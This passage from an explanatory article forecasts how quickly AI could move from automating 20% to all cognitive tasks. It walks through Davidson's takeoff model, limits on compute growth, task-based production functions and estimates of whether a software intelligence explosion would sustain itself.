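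The figures towards the bottom right are probably too short, because slower growth in computation would also slow algorithmic progress. In the model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, halving the growth rate of computation also halves the growth rate of the length of tasks AI can complete.

Most measurements of algorithmic efficiency come from benchmarks, and efficiency may improve faster on benchmarks than on other cognitive work. For this reason, Davidson started from a doubling time of 2.5 years, although most measurements in 2023 showed algorithms doubling in efficiency every one to two years. The left-hand column is the relevant one for readers who share his concern.

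The other reason is that recent growth may already include some help from AI. Using a recent figure as the pace without AI and then adding the effect of automation would count that help twice. The trend in training compute since 2020 is unlikely to include much of this help, because it mostly reflects money and chips. The tenfold estimate for efficiency is more likely to include it.

### How long computation can keep growing

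A training run can use more computation by lasting longer, using a larger share of existing chips, or using newly built ones. The first two have limits. Epoch AI found that the length of leading training runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and that runs longer than about nine months rarely make economic sense. On current trends, runs will reach that length around 2027. Once they stop getting longer, a fivefold annual increase in computation would fall to about 3.6-fold unless developers add chips faster.

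AI developers can still use a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that AI chips equivalent to about 16 million of Nvidia's H100s were operating at the end of 2025. Running for a year at 40% of their peak speed, they could do roughly 2 × 10^29 FLOP, about 400 times as much as Grok 4's training run. No developer could use them all for training, since other companies own most of them and developers also need chips for customers and experiments. OpenAI and Anthropic together had perhaps 15–20% of the total. If they kept quadrupling their computation each year while the world's total tripled, they would have about 80% within five years. After that, their computation could grow little faster than the total.

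The supply of new chips is growing more slowly than training runs. The combined computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a pause between chip generations. Some suppliers are still expanding very quickly. The total computing power of the Google AI chips Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

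Chips also need buildings and electricity. A one-gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, so much of the capacity for 2028 depends on projects that companies are already starting. Fitzgerald notes that Microsoft has already cut its forecast for 2026 spending by $5 billion because other companies delivered capacity late. OpenAI's data centres drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and the company expects to need more than 10 gigawatts in 2027. Cunningham and colleagues name power as a possible limit on growth, along with capital and the size of the economy, but it is harder to say when power would become the tightest limit.

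Money is the easiest limit to quantify. Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading developers can no longer take a larger share of the world's chips, sustaining fourfold growth would require total spending to more than double each year, even with better chips. Doubling every year from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring spending to $8 trillion in 2030, about 8% of today's world output.

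Companies plan to increase spending substantially in 2027, but not to double it. *微軟資本支出低於預期* (2026), from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, reports that Google's parent company, Alphabet, expects to spend over $300 billion, up from about $200 billion in 2026. Existing profits can't pay for much more. *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht* (2026), a German stock-market analysis, reports that Amazon spent $42.4 billion more than its operations brought in over twelve months, and that Meta's investments exceeded its operating cash flow for the first time in the third quarter of 2026.

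Fivefold growth is therefore a reasonable assumption for the next two or three years but a poor one for a decade. The slowdown could begin partway through an interval that starts soon and lasts three or four years, and the interval's length would then fall between the first two rows of the table. Even with flat spending, growth would continue, because companies would keep adding chips to those they already had and the chips would keep improving. Spending could also keep rising quickly if AI made the economy grow much faster.

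### Why a wider gap can bring AGI sooner

The size of the gap explains why AGI can arrive earlier even when takeoff is slower. Suppose AGI is 8 OOMs of effective compute away. Effective compute grows by 0.5 OOMs a year until AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks, then by 1 OOM a year because AI helps with the research.

| Gap | Years until AI can do 20% | Years from 20% to AGI | Total years until AGI |
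|---|---|---|---|
| 2 OOMs | 12 | 2 | 14 |
| 4 OOMs | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| 6 OOMs | 4 | 6 | 10 |

People have to cover three-quarters of the distance at the slower pace if the gap is 2 orders of magnitude, but only a quarter if it is 6.

This result depends on keeping the difficulty of AGI fixed, so that a wider gap brings the 20% milestone closer. If AI instead reaches 20% in eight years regardless of the gap, widening it from 4 to 6 OOMs delays AGI from year 12 to year 14, so the takeoff is slower in this case too.

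Davidson's simulation allows for both effects, because it tends to pair a higher training requirement for AGI with a wider gap. When he lowered the median requirement from about 10^36 to 10^31 FLOP, the median interval fell from 2.9 years to 1.7 and the median date for full automation moved from 2043 to 2033. A forecaster who changes the gap should therefore say which milestone has moved. A wider gap may mean AGI comes sooner if AI turns out to be useful with less training than expected, but it means AGI comes later if the last few tasks turn out to be harder than expected.

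## Adding AI's growing share of research tasks

In Davidson's short calculation, crossing a gap of 4 OOMs in effective compute takes 8 years without help from AI. To include that help, a forecaster has to convert AI's share of research tasks into a research speed-up, which is how many times faster AI progress is than it would be without AI. In the model Davidson used, progress immediately becomes two to eight times as fast when AI does half of the tasks.

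### From a share of tasks to an increase in output

Davidson adapted his model from growth economics. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) treats AI as the latest stage of an automation process more than 200 years old. In its model, production requires many tasks, and people do each one until a machine can take it over. The paper applies this model to the production of ordinary goods and new ideas, and Davidson applied it to research on AI software and chips.

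Suppose an AI company has 100 researchers, and their work divides into ten equally important tasks with ten people on each. AI then takes over five of the tasks. The 100 people can move to the other five, so each of those now gets the work of 20 people. If AI does at least as much on each of its own tasks, the company gets twice as much of everything and its research output doubles. In general, if AI does a share x of the tasks,

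smallest increase in output = 1 ÷ (1 − x)

This holds only if AI does at least as much work as people did on every task it takes over. Davidson treated that as part of what automation means, since a company would have little reason to move its people off a task if less of it then got done.

AI can also do far more than keep up, because a company can run many copies of it. But extra work on the five automated tasks helps less and less, since the other five still get only 20 people's work each. How quickly the benefit fades depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more work on one kind of task makes up for too little work on another. Economists define it as the percentage by which the ratio between two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1%. At an elasticity of 0, extra work on one task is useless without more work on the others, just as extra left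 shoes are useless without right ones. At 1, enough work on one task can make up for any shortage of work on another, as long as the other gets some. Aghion and colleagues assumed a value below 1 and called the result a "weak link" production function, because the scarcest tasks limit total output.

Davidson's best guess corresponds to an elasticity of two-thirds. With equally important tasks, the model then combines them like this:

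output = (average over all tasks of work^−0.5)^−2

Because the inner power is negative, scarce tasks affect the average most. If AI does an unlimited amount of work on its tasks, they add nothing to the average. The remaining tasks are a share 1 − x of the total, and each gets 1 ÷ (1 − x) times as much human work as before. Putting these into the formula gives

largest increase in output = 1 ÷ (1 − x)^3

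| AI's share of tasks | Smallest increase | Largest increase, with unlimited AI labour |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 2 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 8 times |
| 75% | 4 times | 64 times |

Getting close to the largest increase takes a great deal of AI labour. If AI does half the tasks and puts ten times as much work into each as people put into each of theirs, output rises 4.6-fold. With a hundred times as much, it rises 6.6-fold.

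The largest increase also depends heavily on the elasticity, because the power in the formula is 1 ÷ (1 − elasticity). When AI does half of the tasks, an elasticity of 0.5 limits the increase to 4 times, while 0.8 allows 32 times. Davidson described his evidence on this as only weakly relevant, so the smallest increase is the safer figure. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he guessed that AI would speed up research about 1.3-fold after automating 20% of it and about 1.8-fold after automating 40%, close to the smallest increases of 1.25-fold and 1.67-fold.

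Both formulas give an immediate effect, but faster research also uses up the easier discoveries sooner, so the same amount of work later brings less progress. A note in the version that Open Philanthropy published says the calculation is roughly right for a narrow gap but may overstate progress significantly for a wide one.

### When AI matters more than hiring

Growth in effective compute increases AI's contribution to research in two ways. It allows larger training runs, which produce AI that can do more tasks, and it lets companies run more copies of AI on the tasks it can already do. Both lead to better algorithms and chips, which increase effective compute further.

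At first, these loops matter less than hiring more researchers. The *Takeoff speeds report* estimates when this changes, using a simpler version of the model with an elasticity of 1:

growth in research input = (1 − x) × growth in human input + x × growth in effective compute

Davidson expected human input to software research to grow by 25% a year once investment sped up, and effective compute to grow by about 100%. (Both rates compound continuously, so 100% means a 2.7-fold increase each year.) AI therefore adds more than the growth in human input once its share passes about 25%. The threshold for chip research is also about 25%, because he expected human input to grow more slowly there but assumed that equipment, which AI cannot replace, does 30% of the work. The threshold for spending on computation is about 45%.

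These percentages are probably too low, because an elasticity of 1 leaves out the limits that unautomated tasks impose. Davidson suggested that 35% might be more realistic for software. But faster growth in effective compute would lower the threshold, and recent growth has been well above the rate he used.

### A worked example

The following example is an illustration, not a forecast. Effective compute has to grow by 4 OOMs, and without AI's help it grows by 0.5 OOMs a year. AI's share of research tasks rises evenly over those 4 OOMs, from 20% to 100%.

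If all growth speeds up by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − x), the time each stretch takes is multiplied by 1 − x, the share of tasks people still do. Over the first OOM, for example, people do 70% of the tasks on average, so the stretch takes 70% of two years, or 1.4 years.

| Part of the gap | AI's share of research | No help from AI | All growth speeds up | Half of the growth speeds up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
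| First OOM | 20% to 40% | 2 years | 1.4 years | 1.6 years |
| Second OOM | 40% to 60% | 2 years | 1.0 years | 1.3 years |
| Third OOM | 60% to 80% | 2 years | 0.6 years | 0.9 years |
| Fourth OOM | 80% to 100% | 2 years | 0.2 years | 0.4 years |
| Whole gap | | 8 years | 3.2 years | 4.2 years |

When all growth speeds up, there is a shortcut:

years with AI = years without AI × (1 − AI's share of research at the start) ÷ 2

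This gives 8 × 0.8 ÷ 2 = 3.2 years. If AI already does 40% of AI research when it can do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks, the result is 8 × 0.6 ÷ 2 = 2.4 years.

The last column is more realistic because part of the growth comes from spending more on chips, which faster research does not directly increase. In that column, the crossing takes about 4.2 years from a 20% start and 3.5 years from a 40% start. The head start for research saves less than a year either way, and most of the saving comes from the later rise in AI's share.

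Other assumptions matter more than the head start. If all growth sped up by the largest increase, 1 ÷ (1 − x)^3, the crossing would take one year. But research also has a parallelisation penalty, because people working at the same time duplicate effort and wait for one another's results. Davidson's rough best guess was that doubling research input makes progress about 1.6 times as fast. With that penalty and the smallest increase in research output, the crossing would take 4.1 years instead of 3.2.

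Automating the last few research tasks has little effect on how long it takes to cross the gap. Suppose AI never did more than 90% of research, because the rest was something like waiting for experiments to finish. The crossing would then take less than a month longer than 3.2 years. Even if AI's share stopped at 50%, it would take about four and a half years, still much less than eight. Most of the time saved comes while AI's share is moderate, because little of the gap is left by the time AI does nearly everything.

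With more recent growth rates, fivefold a year for training compute and threefold for algorithmic efficiency, the same method gives 3.4 years to cross 4 OOMs without further help from AI. If AI speeds up only efficiency growth, the interval falls to about 1.9 years when AI starts with 20% of research tasks and 1.6 years when it starts with 40%. These intervals are probably somewhat too short, because they leave out diminishing returns and because recent progress may already include some help from AI.

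### Why economists using the same model expect slower change

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, fitted a task model to American economic history and used it to project future growth. The model has a similar feedback loop, in which automation produces ideas and ideas produce more automation. When automation continued at the pace of US private business since 1950, economic growth rose to only 2.5% a year by 2075. When the whole economy automated as quickly as the computer industry has, growth exploded, but not until about 2060. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, also argues that faster growth requires automating the vast majority of weak links, which delays the large gains.

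Both models have weak links, but these results are much slower than Davidson's, mainly because AI takes over new tasks more slowly. Jones and Tonetti based that pace on past decades, while Davidson tied it to the size of the largest training run, which can grow by several orders of magnitude in a few years. Neither basis is strong. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to identify which tasks firms had automated, a step they call "heroic", and AI may spread through tasks faster than earlier machines did. Davidson's link between training compute and tasks is a guess about systems that nobody had built.

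The pattern of automation matters as well as its speed. Aghion and colleagues show that if machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, the economy can grow at a steady rate indefinitely, while the share of tasks that machines do approaches 100% but never reaches it. The interval ends only if AI automates every task, and Davidson ensures this by assuming that some amount of effective compute is enough for AGI.

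The two forecasts also measure different things. Jones and Tonetti forecast income, which may rise only modestly while a few essential tasks still need people, whereas Davidson's interval measures what AI could do. AI could therefore progress through most of that interval before economic growth changed much.

### How the Full Takeoff Model works

The worked example assumes that AI's share of research rises evenly and that the underlying growth rate stays fixed. Davidson's simulation, the Full Takeoff Model, calculates both as it runs. According to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the model's core is three production functions, which are formulas that calculate output from inputs. One covers goods and services, one chip research, and one software research. Each combines human labour, equipment and effective compute.

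The simulation repeats the same steps for each short period of time:

1. It calculates the effective compute in the largest training run.
2. It converts this into the share of tasks that AI can perform. In Davidson's best-guess scenario, AI can perform 20% of tasks at 10^32 FLOP and 100% at 10^36, both measured with 2020 algorithms.
3. It checks whether there are enough chips to run AI on all of those tasks.
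4. It divides people, equipment and AI among the tasks and calculates how much each production function yields.
5. It updates the algorithms, the chips and the size of the economy, then starts again.

The third step rarely causes a delay, because training AGI takes far more computation than running it. If a training run of 10^36 FLOP lasts about four months, or 10^7 seconds, the chips perform the equivalent of 10^29 FLOP a second. If running one AGI takes 10^16 FLOP a second, the same chips can run 10^13 (10 trillion) copies after training. Even a tiny fraction of these would far outnumber the world's AI researchers.

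Investment speeds up when AI can readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks, a point that Davidson called the "wake-up". The number of people working on AI software then grows by 25% a year instead of 20%, and human labour for chip research grows by 17% a year instead of about 4%. Companies also quickly devote more of the world's computation to running AI that does research. A note in the version that Open Philanthropy published puts the wake-up at 3% of tasks instead of 6%.

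The simulation also assumes that AI needs somewhat less training to do research tasks than other cognitive work, so AI can automate them earlier. Davidson assumed that an AGI would do 60 times as much research as a person. The *Takeoff speeds report* gets this figure by multiplying guesses of 10 for faster thinking, 3 for working without sleep or leisure, and 2 for better motivation. With so many copies working this productively, automated research tasks soon have far more labour than the tasks people still do, so the increase in output moves from the smallest in the formula towards the largest.

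In this model, even AI that can do every cognitive task cannot raise output without limit, because equipment does a fixed share of the work. Davidson made what he called wild guesses that unlimited AGIs with no additional equipment would raise the output of goods and services about 6-fold and progress in chip research about 100-fold. In software research, computation for experiments plays the role of equipment, so a shortage of chips can still hold back progress.

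Better software also affects the loop sooner than better chips do. A company can use a better algorithm on all of its existing chips immediately, but a better chip design helps only after factories have made the chips, which sometimes requires building a new factory. Economic growth also increases spending on chips. If AI raises economic growth from 3% to 7% a year, spending on the largest training run also grows 4 percentage points faster. Davidson considered this assumption conservative, because an economy with plenty of AI labour would probably use an unusually large share of that labour to make chips.

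### What the model predicts

Davidson reported several estimates of the interval from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks.

| Calculation | Length of the interval |
|---|---|
| Short calculation without AI's help | 8 years |
| Full model without AI's help | 12 years |
| Full model with AI's help and best-guess inputs | 5 years |
| Median of 10,000 runs with varied inputs | 3 years |

The fall from 12 years to 5 shows the effect of automation, because only AI's help differs between those two rows. This 2.4-fold reduction is close to the 2.5-fold reduction in the worked example when all growth speeds up. Comparing 5 years with the better-known figure of 8 would understate the effect, because the 8-year figure comes from the short calculation, which leaves out bottlenecks.

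The fall from 5 years to 3 comes from varying the inputs across 10,000 runs. For most inputs, each run was equally likely to draw from between a conservative estimate and Davidson's best guess or from between his best guess and an aggressive estimate. The program redrew inputs that implied AI in 2023 could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research, which Davidson thought was false. Redrawing them lowered the median gap from 4 OOMs to 3.3, which reduced the median interval to about 4 years. Allowing for the possibility that research is easier to automate than other work reduced it further, to about 3. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes the website where readers can enter their own values and see the results of the runs.

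The table below shows the spread of results alongside Davidson's own beliefs. All figures are in years and assume that AI can automate all cognitive tasks by 2100. For example, the 10% row shows that one run in ten had an interval shorter than 0.8 years for the general economy.

| Percentile | Simulation: general economy | Simulation: AI research | Davidson's belief: general economy | Davidson's belief: AI research |
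|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.3 | 1 |
| 20% | 1.2 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 2 |
| 50% | 2.9 | 4.3 | 3 | 5 |
| 80% | 7.6 | 9.6 | 10 | 12 |
| 90% | 12.5 | 14.6 | 20 | 25 |

The median of three years is a poor summary on its own, because a fifth of the runs took more than seven and a half years and another fifth took less than about fourteen months.

Davidson's own distribution is wider than the simulation's, because the runs vary the inputs but share the same structure. The simulation assumes that abilities improve smoothly with more effective compute, but he gave about a 6% chance to a large jump around the human level, equal to more than ten years of earlier progress. Mainly for this reason, his probability of an interval shorter than a year was about 10 percentage points higher than the simulation's. He also expected most takeoffs to last about 30% longer than in the simulation, which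 leaves out the time needed to gather data, put new AI to work in research and move people to new tasks. He did not allow for an unusually large effort to slow down because of the risks.

The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives medians of 2045 for AGI and 3.6 years for the interval, while Davidson's summary gives 2043 and 2.9 years. The difference is small compared with the spread between runs, but it is a good reason not to quote the interval to a tenth of a year. How well the model's dates have matched events is a separate question from the length of the interval.

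Simpler comparisons suggest both shorter and longer intervals. Davidson also considered a model that ranks people and AI on a single scale of intelligence, which gave an interval of only six months to two years, but it ignores how uneven AI's abilities are. In chess, Go and checkers, however, AI took decades to pass through the range of human ability. Davidson suggested that those programs improved more slowly because they had less investment and no help from AI in research. He also noted that the range between professional players is much narrower than the range between beginners and champions, and that only professional ability matters for replacing paid work. These points explain part of the difference, but he still considered the slow progress in games an important question for further research.

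### Which inputs matter most

To find out which assumptions affected takeoff speed most, Davidson moved each input from its conservative value to its aggressive one while holding the others fixed. He ranked them in this order:

1. The effective compute needed to train AGI
2. The effective FLOP gap
3. The parallelisation penalty in research
4. The returns to software research, which measure how quickly progress gets harder
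5. How much easier AI research is to automate than the general economy
6. How strongly unautomated cognitive tasks hold back research
7. How far longer thinking can make up for less training

The training requirement comes first because it affects the interval in two ways. If AGI takes less effective compute to train, the compute gap is likely to be smaller. The interval also starts sooner, when the largest training run still uses a small share of the world's chips, so developers can cross much of the gap quickly by using a larger share. When Davidson lowered the median requirement to about 10^31 FLOP, the interval was less than 3.9 years in 80% of simulation runs, down from 7.6 years.

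The inputs most specific to the argument about early automation rank only fifth and sixth. Two forecasters who agree exactly about AI's role in research can therefore still disagree by years if they differ about the size of the gap.

This ranking depends on how wide a range Davidson chose for each input. An input can rank low because he was fairly sure of its value, even if a change of a given size would have a large effect. Changing one input at a time also misses how inputs interact. For example, a higher elasticity has little effect while AI does hardly any research, but a large effect once AI does most of it and companies can run billions of copies.

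## Testing whether the acceleration sustains itself

AI can speed up research without starting a self-sustaining acceleration. Suppose a company hands all of its software research to AI, and progress immediately becomes eight times as fast. If later discoveries are harder to make, progress may then slow down again. The acceleration sustains itself only if each improvement in the AI more than makes up for the added difficulty, so that progress keeps getting faster without extra people or chips.

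Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimated these two effects separately. They imagined AI that could replace each researcher at an AI company with 30 equally able copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. They expected software progress to initially be 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8, and gave about a 60% chance that it would speed up further after that.

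A forecaster cannot tell from the current pace of progress whether the acceleration sustains itself. In the mathematical model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026), more chips, money or researchers can make progress fast without making it self-sustaining, and a self-sustaining acceleration can begin too slowly for anyone to notice. The forecaster needs to know how quickly research gets harder and how much improvements in AI help with it.

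### The equation and its threshold

Most of these tests start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Applied to AI software, it becomes

growth rate of software = constant × (research effort)^λ ÷ (level of software)^β

The first exponent, λ (lambda), represents the parallelisation penalty, and a lower value means a larger penalty. Davidson's rough best guess corresponds to a λ of about 0.7. The second, β (beta), measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, growth from the same effort slows by about 30% each time software doubles.

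While people do the research, progress stays steady only if companies add researchers fast enough to offset the growing difficulty. That requires λ × growth in effort to equal β × growth in software, which rearranges to

returns to software research = growth in software ÷ growth in research effort = λ ÷ β

The returns are the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Effort is cumulative because progress builds on all earlier work. In a year, 200 people add twice as much effort as 100 people. Software can also double by gaining new abilities. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, count an improvement as a doubling if it helps AI research as much as running twice as many copies of the AI would.

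Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as good supplies twice as much AI labour, so research effort rises in proportion to the level of software. Substituting one for the other gives

growth rate of software = constant × (level of software)^(λ − β)

If λ is larger than β, which means the returns exceed one, the exponent is positive and growth gets faster as software improves. If the returns are below one, growth slows, and if they are exactly one, software keeps doubling at a constant pace.

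### Three rounds of the loop

Suppose AI has just taken over all software research and the first doubling of software takes 30 days. Each doubling also doubles AI labour. The example leaves out the parallelisation penalty to keep the arithmetic simple.

With returns of 0.7, doubling software takes 1 ÷ 0.7, or 1.43, doublings of cumulative effort. Each software doubling therefore needs 2^1.43, or 2.7, times as much work as the last. Twice as much labour is available, so it takes 1.35 times as long. With returns of 1.3, each software doubling needs only 1.7 times as much work as the last and takes 0.85 times as long.

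| Round | AI labour | Work needed, returns of 0.7 | Time | Work needed, returns of 1.3 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | 30 days | 1 | 30 days |
| Second | 2 | 2.7 | 40 days | 1.7 | 26 days |
| Third | 4 | 7.2 | 54 days | 2.9 | 22 days |

Software is eight times as good after three rounds in both cases, but getting there takes 125 days with the lower returns and 77 with the higher. The fifth doubling takes 98 days with the lower returns and 16 with the higher. A parallelisation penalty would bring both cases closer to a constant pace. With λ at 0.7, each round would take 23% longer than the last with the lower returns and 11% less time with the higher.

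If the returns stayed at 1.3 forever, software would double infinitely many times within about 200 days. That is physically impossible, so the returns must eventually fall. Davidson and Houlden assumed that they decline steadily until software reaches a ceiling. They guessed that the ceiling was 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above the first AI able to automate all AI research, but described this distance as a massive uncertainty. Their simulations, with chips fixed, gave about a 60% chance that a single year would bring more than three years of AI progress at the recent pace, and about a 20% chance that it would bring more than ten.

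How much the returns affect takeoff speed depends on how much of the gap remains when AI takes over research. The next table extends the same example, treating each doubling of software as a doubling of effective compute.

| Distance left to AGI | Returns of 0.7 | Returns of 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 OOM | 5 months | 3 months |
| 2 OOMs | 18 months | 4 months |
| 4 OOMs | 12 years | 6 months |

In Davidson's 2023 simulation, the median date for automating all AI research came only about three months before the median date for automating all cognitive tasks in the economy. If that is right, little of the gap between economic milestones is left once AI research is fully automated, and returns above one mainly affect what happens after AGI. They affect the gap much more if AI takes over research early. Lower returns would also make the speed-up from partial automation fade sooner.

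### What past research suggests about the returns

The returns are easier to estimate than either exponent because they are a ratio of two growth rates. For algorithms in general, Eth and Davidson divided a typical efficiency gain of 28% a year by the growth in American programming jobs and computer science degrees, about 7% a year, which gives returns of about 4. They took the other estimates below from more careful work by Epoch AI.

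| Field | Central estimate of the returns |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Reinforcement learning (amount of data needed) | 1.6 |
| Programs that solve logic puzzles | 3.5 |
| Linear programming, a method for finding the best plan within fixed limits | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Eth and Davidson gave the most weight to image recognition, where the plausible range ran from 0.8 to 2.4. Even this estimate is for the efficiency of training a model, but the amount of AI labour depends on the efficiency of running one. The two may improve at similar rates. OpenAI found that training efficiency in image recognition doubled about every 16 months and running efficiency about every 15.

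Eth and Davidson then adjusted the historical figures in both directions. Better ways of using a trained model multiply the gains from better training, which might double the returns, and new abilities might double them again. Their best guess was therefore 1 to 4. But the historical gains came while computation was growing quickly, so researchers could run more experiments and look for easy discoveries at scales nobody had tried. They therefore lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2 for a fixed stock of chips. They put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 30% to 60%, assuming that AI had automated all AI research and people did not deliberately prevent the explosion.

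These adjustments are judgements, and each is large enough to move the returns across the threshold. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, calculated that allowing for limited experiment compute cuts the returns to about a third, which puts them below one. Davidson and Houlden made a smaller deduction for the same problem and estimated a median of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

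### Adding better chips and more chips

AI could also design better chips and, with robots, build more of them. In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill estimated the chance that each of these loops could sustain an acceleration on its own. All three researchers worked with the research organisation Forethought.

| Loop | Returns | Chance that it accelerates alone |
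|---|---|---|
| Software | About 1, possibly slightly higher | 50% |
| Chip technology | Comfortably above 1 | 65% |
| Chip production | Very probably above 1 | 80% |

The chip technology estimate starts from recent returns of about 5. Multiplying this by 60%, the assumed share of human thinking in chip research, gives 3. Doubling that gives 6, because better chips allow both more copies of an AI and larger training runs. The estimate then falls to about 4 because the easy discoveries run out, and falls further because experts think the current kind of chip is approaching physical limits.

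Chip production starts with an advantage, because doubling the number of robots doubles how many new ones they can build. That alone gives returns of one, and any improvement in the robots raises them further. Scarce raw materials could lower returns, although innovation has more than made up for such shortages in the past.

The returns of different loops add together. If software and chip technology each had returns of 0.6, neither could sustain an acceleration alone, but their combined returns of 1.2 could. Davidson and colleagues gave about a 75% chance of acceleration from software and chip technology together, and about 90% from all three loops. They excluded regulation and other human obstacles, so the true chances are lower.

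The software loop is the least likely of the three to accelerate, but it is probably the most important over an interval of only a few years, because the other two take longer. Better chips take effect later than better software, and the third loop also needs robots that can build chip factories.

### Why capability and efficiency must both improve

The Jones equation treats research effort as a single quantity, which implies that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli objects that, by this logic, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The same objection applies to assuming that more copies of an AI can make up for the part of the work it cannot do.

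Tadepalli therefore combines the equation with a model of separate research tasks. Capability is the share of tasks AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work AI does on those tasks per unit of computation, including improvements in quality. The stock of chips and the number of researchers are fixed.

If only efficiency improves, AI does more and more work on the tasks it can already do, but the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. If capability improves without efficiency, the company has to spread the same amount of AI labour over more tasks. A software intelligence explosion therefore requires returns above one for both efficiency and capability, and the lower of the two returns determines the long-run pace.

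The efficiency returns are the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of staff at leading AI companies. Tadepalli combines four estimates of algorithmic progress into growth of about 2.5-fold a year, while staff grew about 2.4-fold a year. The ratio of the logarithms is 0.92 ÷ 0.86, or 1.07. Each doubling of cumulative research effort therefore makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the doubling needed to keep up the pace.

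Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so measuring capability takes more steps:

1. METR found that the length of task AI could complete half the time had doubled every 131 days since 2023.
2. Tadepalli attributes 46% of this growth to better software and the rest to more training compute.
3. In a set of 96 tasks that METR had timed people doing, the distribution of the longest tasks suggests that each doubling in length lets AI do about 60% of the remaining human work.
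4. As the human share shrinks, the limit that it places on research output rises. This is the limit from the earlier task model, with a slightly lower elasticity of substitution of 0.61.

Better software alone doubles that limit about 4.3 times a year, while research effort doubles about 1.2 times a year. The ratio of the two rates is Tadepalli's estimate of the capability returns, 3.45.

Both estimates are very uncertain, so Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from plausible ranges.

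| | Baseline | 95% interval | Simulations above one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both | | | 49% |

Tadepalli points out that the 49% depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs, so it is not the probability of an explosion. The finding that efficiency is the tighter limit is more robust. Efficiency had the lower returns in 80% of simulations, and in 37% it was the only thing preventing an explosion.

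Better data on efficiency growth would also do the most to settle the question. Learning its exact rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the model, while learning all the other inputs together would remove 24%. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

Recalculating the efficiency returns with other figures that Tadepalli lists shows how little it takes to change the answer.

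| Change to the calculation | Efficiency returns |
|---|---|
| None | 1.07 |
| Use only the estimate based on the falling price of running models | 1.36 |
| Use only algorithmic gains that do not depend on the size of the training run | 0.10 |
| Count experiment compute as part of research effort | 0.80 |
| Use staff growth across the whole AI sector, about 23% a year | about 4 |

The capability estimate has weaknesses too. Only 15 of METR's 96 tasks took people longer than four hours, and those 15 determine how quickly longer tasks become automatable in the model. Including tasks longer than one hour lowers the baseline capability returns from 3.45 to about 1.4. The model also leaves out experiment compute, which could make an explosion look too likely. But it would count AI that became far better than people at choosing research directions only as more efficient at that task, so it may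 miss an explosion driven by superhuman judgement.

### Whether the loop is strong enough yet

Cunningham and colleagues asked whether AI already helps research enough to sustain an acceleration. They measured AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

returns to research × gain in research effort per point × points gained from better algorithms > 1

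They set the returns to research at 1 because both algorithmic efficiency and research effort had been growing about threefold a year. Judging from past models, doubling effective compute adds about 4.5 points, so gaining one point requires algorithms that are roughly 15% more efficient. With returns of 1, that improvement requires roughly 15% more cumulative research effort. Each point must therefore raise research productivity by at least 15%, or the next point will take longer to reach.

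They estimate the actual gain at about 9% per point. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, while 15% per point would have required roughly a tenfold gain.

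Cunningham and colleagues thought the engineers' figure was very probably too high, and a lower figure would put the loop further below the threshold. The figure also measures help with people's own tasks, but research depends on other inputs too. The comparison is also loose because the engineers were describing a different model, Claude Mythos Preview.

However, 9% is an average over a period in which AI became much more useful for research. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each would have been worth 19%, which is above the threshold. The threshold is also uncertain, falling to about 8% if the returns to research are 2 and rising to about 30% if they are 0.5. The calculation is therefore reasonable evidence that the loop was too weak to sustain itself over the period as a whole, but poor evidence about how close it is to doing so now.

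Looking at only one company could also understate the loop. In Burtsev's model, improvements that spread between companies can sustain an acceleration even if no company could do so alone. His threshold is also one, but his score compares how much a gain helps later research with the added difficulty. If two companies each score 0.7 from their own improvements and 0.4 from the other's, together they reach 1.1 and pass the threshold.

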